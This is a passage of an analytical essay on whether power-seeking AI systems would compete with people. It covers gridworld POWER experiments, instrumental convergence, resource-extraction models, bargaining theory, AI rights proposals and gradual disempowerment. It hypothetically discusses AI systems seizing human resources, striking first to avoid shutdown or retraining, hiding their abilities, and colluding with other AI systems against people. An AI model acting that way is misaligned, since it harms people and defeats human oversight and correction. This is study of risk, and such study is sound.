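When the agents' goals were statistically independent, the correlation was about −0.5. H had the most POWER when it was in the centre and A was in a corner, while A's POWER hardly depended on where H was. The agents tended to favour opposite positions even though their goals were unrelated, which Harris and Suo call "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

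They then gave the agents the same goal in some cases and independent goals in the rest. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached zero when their goals were identical in about 20 per cent of cases. This threshold depends on that way of mixing goals, so we can't use it to infer how closely a real AI's goals would have to match ours.

### Goals about where the other agent is

The agents on this grid could pass through each other and used nothing up, so it is surprising that they competed at all. They did so because Harris and Suo, as they explain in a footnote, drew a separate random reward for every combination of the two agents' positions. H might value the top-left cell highly while A is in the centre and not at all once A takes a step to the right. Whenever A moved, H faced a completely new set of rewards. The two agents' goals were unrelated to each other, but each goal depended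 as much on the other agent's position as on the agent's own.

A smaller case shows how this creates competition. Suppose each agent can stand on either of two spots, which makes four combinations, and each agent's goal gives every combination a random value between 0 and 1. If A can't move, H chooses between two combinations and can expect 0.67, while A can expect 0.5. If A can move as well, and they learn in the same order as in the experiment, A can expect 0.67 but H can expect only 0.62. H does worse because A uses its extra option to choose a combination that suits A. If each agent cared only about its own spot, H could expect 0.67 in both cases.

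On the full grid, too, if the agents could share cells and their goals depended only on their own positions, neither could affect the other. Each agent's POWER would depend only on its own cell, so the correlation between H's POWER and A's across all 81 combinations would be zero. All the competition between agents that could share cells therefore comes from the assumption that their goals cover both positions.

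The experiment is still informative about some goals, those that concern the whole state of the world. Two agents that want to arrange the same world differently are in much the same position as two agents with buttons wired to a single lamp. But many goals concern only a small part of the world. Someone who wants to finish a book at home usually doesn't care which street a stranger is walking down. The experiment shows that agents with independent goals about a shared world tend to compete, which is a narrower claim than that agents with unrelated goals do.

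H's fixed policy probably matters too. Harris and Suo think A's POWER hardly depended on H's position because A could exploit H's predictable behaviour almost perfectly. A human who could respond to the AI might do better, or at least be harder to exploit. Harris and Suo also say early tests gave noticeably different results when A followed a different policy while H was learning.

### Forbidding the agents to share a cell

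Harris and Suo's second world was a maze with 31 open cells. They ran it first with the old rules and then with a rule that the agents couldn't occupy the same cell, so one could physically block the other. The goals were independent and still covered both agents' positions. Short-sighted agents had a γ of 0.1, so a reward one step later was worth a tenth as much. Far-sighted agents had a γ of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps later was still worth more than a third of its full value. The table gives the correlation between the two agents' POWER.

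| | Agents could share a cell | Agents could not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the rule made the competition slightly weaker. Two agents standing next to each other were in each other's way, so both had less POWER there, which gave them a shared reason to keep apart.

For far-sighted agents, the rule made the competition stronger. The maze had a dead-end corridor, and A could trap H by standing at its entrance. A had the most POWER when H was in the corridor and A was close enough to block H in, and H had much less POWER in those positions. This effect appeared abruptly as Harris and Suo made the agents more far-sighted, which surprised them. Below a γ of about 0.9, A seemed to get no benefit from being able to trap H.

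Trapping H helps A directly because A's goals here are partly about where H is. In the example of the two rooms, the agent only wanted to reach as many cells as possible, so it had no reason to lock the door. If A cared only about its own position, trapping H would help only by keeping H out of its way. The corridor is therefore good evidence that physical obstruction can increase competition, but the result partly depends on how Harris and Suo defined the goals.

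In their earlier work with a single agent, Harris and Suo found that a short-sighted agent had high POWER at every junction in the maze, whereas a far-sighted one had the most POWER in a few central cells. They took this as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete for those cells. But in these experiments, when agents could share cells, the far-sighted pair had the weaker negative correlation. If two agents can occupy a central cell at once, it is valuable to both without their having to compete for it.

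A single correlation can also hide rivalry over particular things. In an example from Harris and Suo, two friends playing Minecraft might benefit from each other's work in most situations, so their POWER could be positively correlated overall, but only one of them can mine a given block of gold.

Harris and Suo describe their results as anecdotal examples, not a systematic study, and say it would be good news if the competition turned out to be less robust than they think. The most informative test would be to forbid the agents to share cells but make each agent's goal depend only on its own position. Any competition would then come from the agents getting in each other's way. Harris's company, Gladstone AI, has published the code for measuring POWER as a toolkit called POWERplay, which other researchers could use as a starting point for such a test.

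Even a robust result on a grid would not show how far it applies to trained AI systems. Turner later added a warning to Stavrianos's post, saying that it is a misconception to treat a reward function as a trained system's goal. In his view, rewards mostly determine how strongly each experience changes the system during training, and the system may not end up pursuing reward at all. If so, averaging over random reward functions might not be a good way to represent such systems' goals.

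## Does rivalry over options lead power-seeking agents into conflict?

Harris and Suo's agents competed largely because each had a goal about where the other one stood. The older argument that AI systems will compete for power starts from the usefulness of resources for almost anything an agent might want, so it doesn't depend on such goals.

### From useful resources to seized ones

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that AI systems with harmless goals may still do harm, because almost any goal gives a capable system the same few "drives". His later *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that only wants to play good chess. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro adds that such systems will want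 resources early, partly to use them for longer and partly because whoever gets them first can keep others from using them. The second reason applies only to resources that someone can use up or withhold.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, such as survival and resources, because these would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals.

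Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model this mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and the resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent values only the final state of each region, and it chooses the strategy with the highest total value across all regions.

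Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, perhaps the one where people live, so that it values all of that region's possible states equally. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region if two conditions hold:

1. The agent can extract them without any lasting cost, using only resources that its plans elsewhere leave idle. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch". Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually repay the energy that went into them.
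2. With the extracted resources, the agent can achieve more in the other regions than it could without them.

Even if the agent cares about the region, the result still holds as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the region's state could matter to it.

Their illustration is a universe of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burned. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, which the agent can use to flip another bit. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which starts with eight 0s, and a second region has eight bits in a pattern that its residents value. If the agent leaves the residents alone, it can get at most four 1s, by burning four of its own bits and flipping the other four. If it burns all the residents' bits, it can get eight. It would leave the residents in peace only if it valued leaving them completely undisturbed at least as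 much as four extra 1s.

An agent that cares about the residents' region won't necessarily protect it either. If the agent also wanted 1s there, it would burn or flip the bits until at most one 0 was left, whatever pattern the residents preferred.

### What the model assumes about other agents

The example is rivalrous by design, since a burned bit is gone for everyone, but the theorem doesn't assume rivalry. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe an agent as "seizing resources" whenever its own pool of resources grows, and their model allows techniques to count as resources. The theorem would therefore cover an agent that learned a useful technique from the residents' library without taking anything from anyone.

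The residents also have no strategies of their own and appear only as part of how their region responds to the agent's actions. If they fought back and destroyed equipment that the agent couldn't replace, extraction would cause a lasting loss, and the theorem would no longer apply. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model handles other agents only if the agent can already predict the results of acting around them. The model also lets the agent act in every region at once, so dealing with the residents never keeps it from doing something more profitable.

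The model is more useful against the idea that powerful AI systems would ignore us because space has far more resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that the agent can take resources from both Earth and the asteroids, and that it will take Earth's unless doing so uses more resources than it gains. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds another 100 million or so in plants and other living matter, and they doubt that extraction would use more energy than that.

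But this reply holds only if the agent can always use more resources. If it already has enough to do everything it wants, extra resources don't let it achieve anything further, and the second condition fails.

Some critics expect AI systems to cooperate because trade is also useful for almost any goal. In the model, an agent trades only while trade brings it more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think trade would probably be the easiest way for an AI to get resources from people, as long as the AI isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

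### The missing steps

None of these authors lists all the steps between one agent finding power useful and other agents losing it. We can reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. More power would help the agent achieve its goals.
2. Some of that power is rivalrous at the margin, meaning that the next bit of it the agent gains is one that somebody else loses.
3. Taking it pays better than trading for it, sharing it or finding it elsewhere.
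4. The agent is able to take it.

The margin matters because the same resource can be rivalrous at one time and not at another. An agent, like a data centre on PJM's grid, could use a great deal of electricity without limiting anyone else's use until the grid approached its limit.

Agents can avoid conflict at the third step, even over a rivalrous resource, and weakness prevents it at the fourth. Arguments about AI often cover why power is useful in detail and everything else only briefly. Bales (2024) similarly complains in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that researchers have concentrated on whether AI systems might gain vast power and have comparatively neglected whether people would lose power as a result.

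### When AI systems gain power, do people lose it?

Bales argues that one party's gain in power isn't always another's loss, because "power" has two senses. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and illegitimate power of this kind disempowers the person subject to it. Power to do things can grow for several parties at once. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the cured patients can do more too. Instrumental convergence is a claim about power to do things, so it doesn't follow that people will probably lose power if AI systems gain it. Arguing that it does confuses the two senses.

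Even power over others need not disempower them. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players agree to this and become better athletes, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them.

Bales sees two less direct routes from AI power to human disempowerment. An AI system might want control over people either to use their labour or to stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor. Both routes require the system's abilities to fall in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to control people but not so capable that it has little use for their work and little to fear from them. If abilities grow gradually, systems may pass through this zone. But the zone might not exist, because any system strong enough to control people might already be too capable to have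 a reason to.

The other route to conflict is through resources. An AI system that takes land, energy or materials may leave people with too little, even if it has no interest in controlling them. This route doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, since the system can gain from the resources whether or not people are useful or dangerous to it. The risk depends on how much the system's goal requires. A trading system whose goal is to advise on one purchase within the next minute needs very little, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, never has enough.

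Bales also distinguishes three ways people could be worse off. They could come under illegitimate control, lose the ability to build good lives, or lose their influence over how civilisation develops. The last can happen without the other two. Suppose humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way. Everyone could still have at least as many reachable futures as today, but people would have no say in most of what happened. Their share of influence would have fallen because the AI systems had gained so much.

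Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems will be far more capable than people and have unlimited ambitions. He considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably.

### Agents that want different kinds of power

Two agents are rivals for power only if they want the same power. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that in such cases no measure of power is always enough to predict which option an agent with unknown goals would prefer.

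We can illustrate Tarsney's proof with four possible outcomes. A shield lets its holder rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A lever lets its holder raise the chance of any one outcome to a half and leaves the others at a sixth each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one is certain to be satisfied with the shield, but has only a five-in-six chance with the lever. An agent that wants only one particular outcome has a one-in-three chance with the shield and a one-in-two chance with the lever. So neither device gives its holder more power regardless of what the holder wants. If there is one shield and one lever, these two agents won't compete over who gets which, though Tarsney doesn't draw this conclusion.

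Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent. The agent that wants one particular outcome would much rather have it than the shield or the lever. The agent that is happy with every outcome but one would neither gain nor lose by trading the shield for it. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive as absolute power. Tarsney therefore thinks that predictions of power-seeking are stronger for AI systems with a good chance of near-absolute power. They are much weaker in a world like ours, where nobody can hope for near-absolute power, and seeking power is risky and may mean giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

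Even absolute power isn't necessarily rivalrous. In Tarsney's example, several friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that each would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. But if the friends want different toppings and won't give way, one can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney suggests that power must then be at least partly rivalrous, and leaves a formal treatment to later research. If he is right, power-seeking is easiest to predict in the same situation where it would harm others most.

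### Useful goals and pursued goals

In a June 2026 paper, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that the usual statements of instrumental convergence run together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
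- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad could use more money, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The money is rivalrous and, in his example, he is able to take it, but he cares more about these other values. The third step of the reconstruction must therefore account for everything the agent values, not just the goal that the extra power would serve.

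One reply, based on Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, is that other values hold an agent back only if they outweigh what it stands to gain. A scruple that prevents a bank robbery might not stop an agent that could gain a whole planet. Thorstad answers that we need a reason to expect an AI system's values to be so badly wrong. He notes that language models understand moral considerations well. When he told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it still refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

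The chatbot's answer is reassuring about how the model interprets an instruction, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do while working alone on a long task, since describing the right action in a conversation is much easier than taking it when something else is at stake. Thorstad's point about the burden of proof doesn't depend on that answer and is harder to dismiss.

Thorstad also doubts that we can predict behaviour by counting options. Turner and colleagues' theorems imply that most goals favour staying switched on, because an agent that shuts down can reach only one state. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in forever but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most goals favour going there. So either we could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland,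 or counting options is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

An agent in Dreamland uses nothing that anyone else might want, apart from the hardware it runs on. So an agent that cared only about having many options could have them without taking any from others. Rivalry arises when agents want particular results in a world they share. Thorstad also mentions the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

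### Why rivals may prefer a deal

Two agents may want the same rivalrous thing and have no scruples about taking it, yet still not fight. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some agreement that both prefer to fighting.

Suppose two agents want a prize worth 100. If they fight, the stronger agent has a 70 per cent chance of winning, the weaker has a 30 per cent chance, and each loses 10 whoever wins. The stronger can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting, and the weaker can expect 30 − 10 = 20. These add up to 80, so they have another 20 to share if they don't fight. Any split that gives the stronger agent more than 60 and less than 80 is better for both than a fight.

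A deal avoids the cost of fighting, but the weaker side can still lose options. If each agent started with 50, the stronger could credibly threaten to fight for more, and the weaker would do better to hand over up to 30 than to resist. If the stronger side's chance of winning rose to 95 per cent, the weaker could expect −5 from fighting and would be better off giving up the whole prize, so a peaceful deal could leave it with as little as a defeat would.

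### When bargaining fails

Fearon asked what could lead rational states to fight in spite of this, and he identified three obstacles.

**Private information.** Suppose the stronger side has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 95 per cent. It can now expect 85 from fighting, so it won't accept less. The weaker side still believes the chance is 70 per cent and won't concede more than 80. If both knew the truth, they would both prefer a split of 90 to 10 to fighting. But the stronger side can't just announce the weapon, because it would have a reason to claim one even if it had none. Demonstrating the weapon might also show the other side how to defend against it.

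**Agents may also fight because nobody can enforce their promises.** Suppose instead that both sides know the current odds, but the stronger side will have a 95 per cent chance of winning next year. They could agree now to split the prize 70 to 30 next year. By then, the stronger side could expect 85 from fighting, so it would demand at least that much and leave the weaker side with 15 at most. The weaker side can expect 20 from fighting today, so it attacks. Both would have preferred the original agreement, and the stronger side may have offered it sincerely, but nothing would have forced it to keep its promise.

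When a prize is indivisible, one side must go without it, and each side would rather fight than get nothing. They could still take turns, compensate the loser or draw lots, for example with a 70 per cent chance for the stronger side. Fearon thought that such arrangements made true indivisibility a less convincing explanation for war. But they require the loser to accept the result or the winner to pay compensation, and either might break its promise. First place in a ranking is also hard to divide, and money is poor compensation for an agent that cares only about being ahead.

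All three obstacles could affect dealings between people and AI systems. A new system's abilities are hard to measure, and the system might gain by hiding or exaggerating them. Rapid improvement would greatly change the balance of power within a year. And if both sides wanted final control over the same decisions, it is not obvious how they would divide that control.

Some of the same obstacles might be smaller between AI systems. Bales raises the possibility that they will have better ways of cooperating with each other than with people. If so, AI systems might avoid fighting among themselves by making agreements at people's expense.

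### Trading with AI systems

Bales thinks an AI system might often do better by trading with people than by forcing them to work. People would probably retaliate against force, with the help of any AI systems they still controlled. If there were several powerful systems, people could also form alliances with some against others.

But having many possible partners may not always favour peace. Bales cites Philippe Martin and colleagues (2008), who found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many others can make it more likely, because each country then depends less on any one partner. He suggests that trade might therefore do most to keep the peace if there were only one advanced AI.

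In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose using law to make such trade possible. They argue that people and AI systems with different goals could end up in a prisoner's dilemma. People can switch off or retrain a system whose goals they dislike, so the system has a reason to attack first, which gives people a reason to act before it does. Neither side can rely on the other's promise of peace. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring claims in court. Both sides could then gain from a long series of small exchanges, and would lose those future gains by attacking.

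For example, if trade is worth 10 a year to an AI system and a successful attack would bring a one-time gain of 50, the system gains more by continuing to trade if it expects trade to last more than five years (ignoring any discount for later gains). The risk of a failed attack would make trade even more attractive.

One objection is that people may eventually have nothing worth buying. The usual answer is comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or pack 100 boxes in an hour, while a person can write one report or pack ten boxes. The system gives up one report for every box it packs. If it instead gives the person half a report for each box they pack, it gains five reports for every hour the person works, even though it is better at both jobs.

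This shows that trading is better for the system than ignoring the person, but not that it is better than taking what the person has. If the land and energy that support one person could run another copy of the system, taking them would bring it 100 reports an hour instead of five. Whether trading is better therefore depends on whether human work is worth more to the system than everything people need to stay alive. As AI systems become more productive, the value of those resources may grow faster than the value of human work.

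Enforcement is another difficulty. A legislature that grants rights to AI systems can repeal them, and AI systems might become too powerful for courts to hold them to their contracts. Property rights could speed this up, because a system that works and invests within the law may become rich enough to change the odds in a fight. A shift in power of this kind made the weaker side attack in Fearon's second case.

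Salib and Goldstein's defenders could reply that a legal system protects AI systems from each other as well as from people. An AI with a lot of property would have reason to support courts that punish theft, whoever the victim is. This is plausible, but many societies have had courts that reliably protected some people's property while letting those people take everyone else's. People would be safer if excluding them from the law's protection also put the AI systems' property at risk.

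### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over these functions, institutions will need people less and have less reason to respond to them. Competition could drive this even if no AI system seeks power. A company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that replaces them with AI, and a country that limits such replacement may fall behind its rivals.

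In Emerson's theory of power, a person's power over an institution equals the institution's dependence on that person, so it shrinks when the institution finds an alternative. Suppose a strike costs a company 100 a day. If AI systems can do nine tenths of the work, the same strike costs it only 10. The workers can still walk out, and nobody has taken anything from them, but walking out now puts much less pressure on the company.

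The loss doesn't follow the four steps of the reconstruction, because no agent decides to take anything. AI labour also isn't rivalrous with human labour in the sense of using it up. A person can still translate a document that a machine has translated. But the machine makes translation less scarce, and translators had influence only because others couldn't easily do without them.

An optimist might answer that people would still have votes and could own the AI companies, so they might live on the profits and have far more options than today. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident, because governments and legal systems also depend on people's cooperation, which helps keep votes and property rights effective. A government that can raise revenue from automated companies and keep order with automated police has less to fear from ignoring its citizens.

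Both could be right for a time. A person with a generous income from AI profits might be able to travel, study and get medical treatment that nobody can buy today. That person would have more reachable futures over the next year than ever before. Over the next 50 years, though, much would depend on whether the government continued the payments, and the person might have no way to make it do so.
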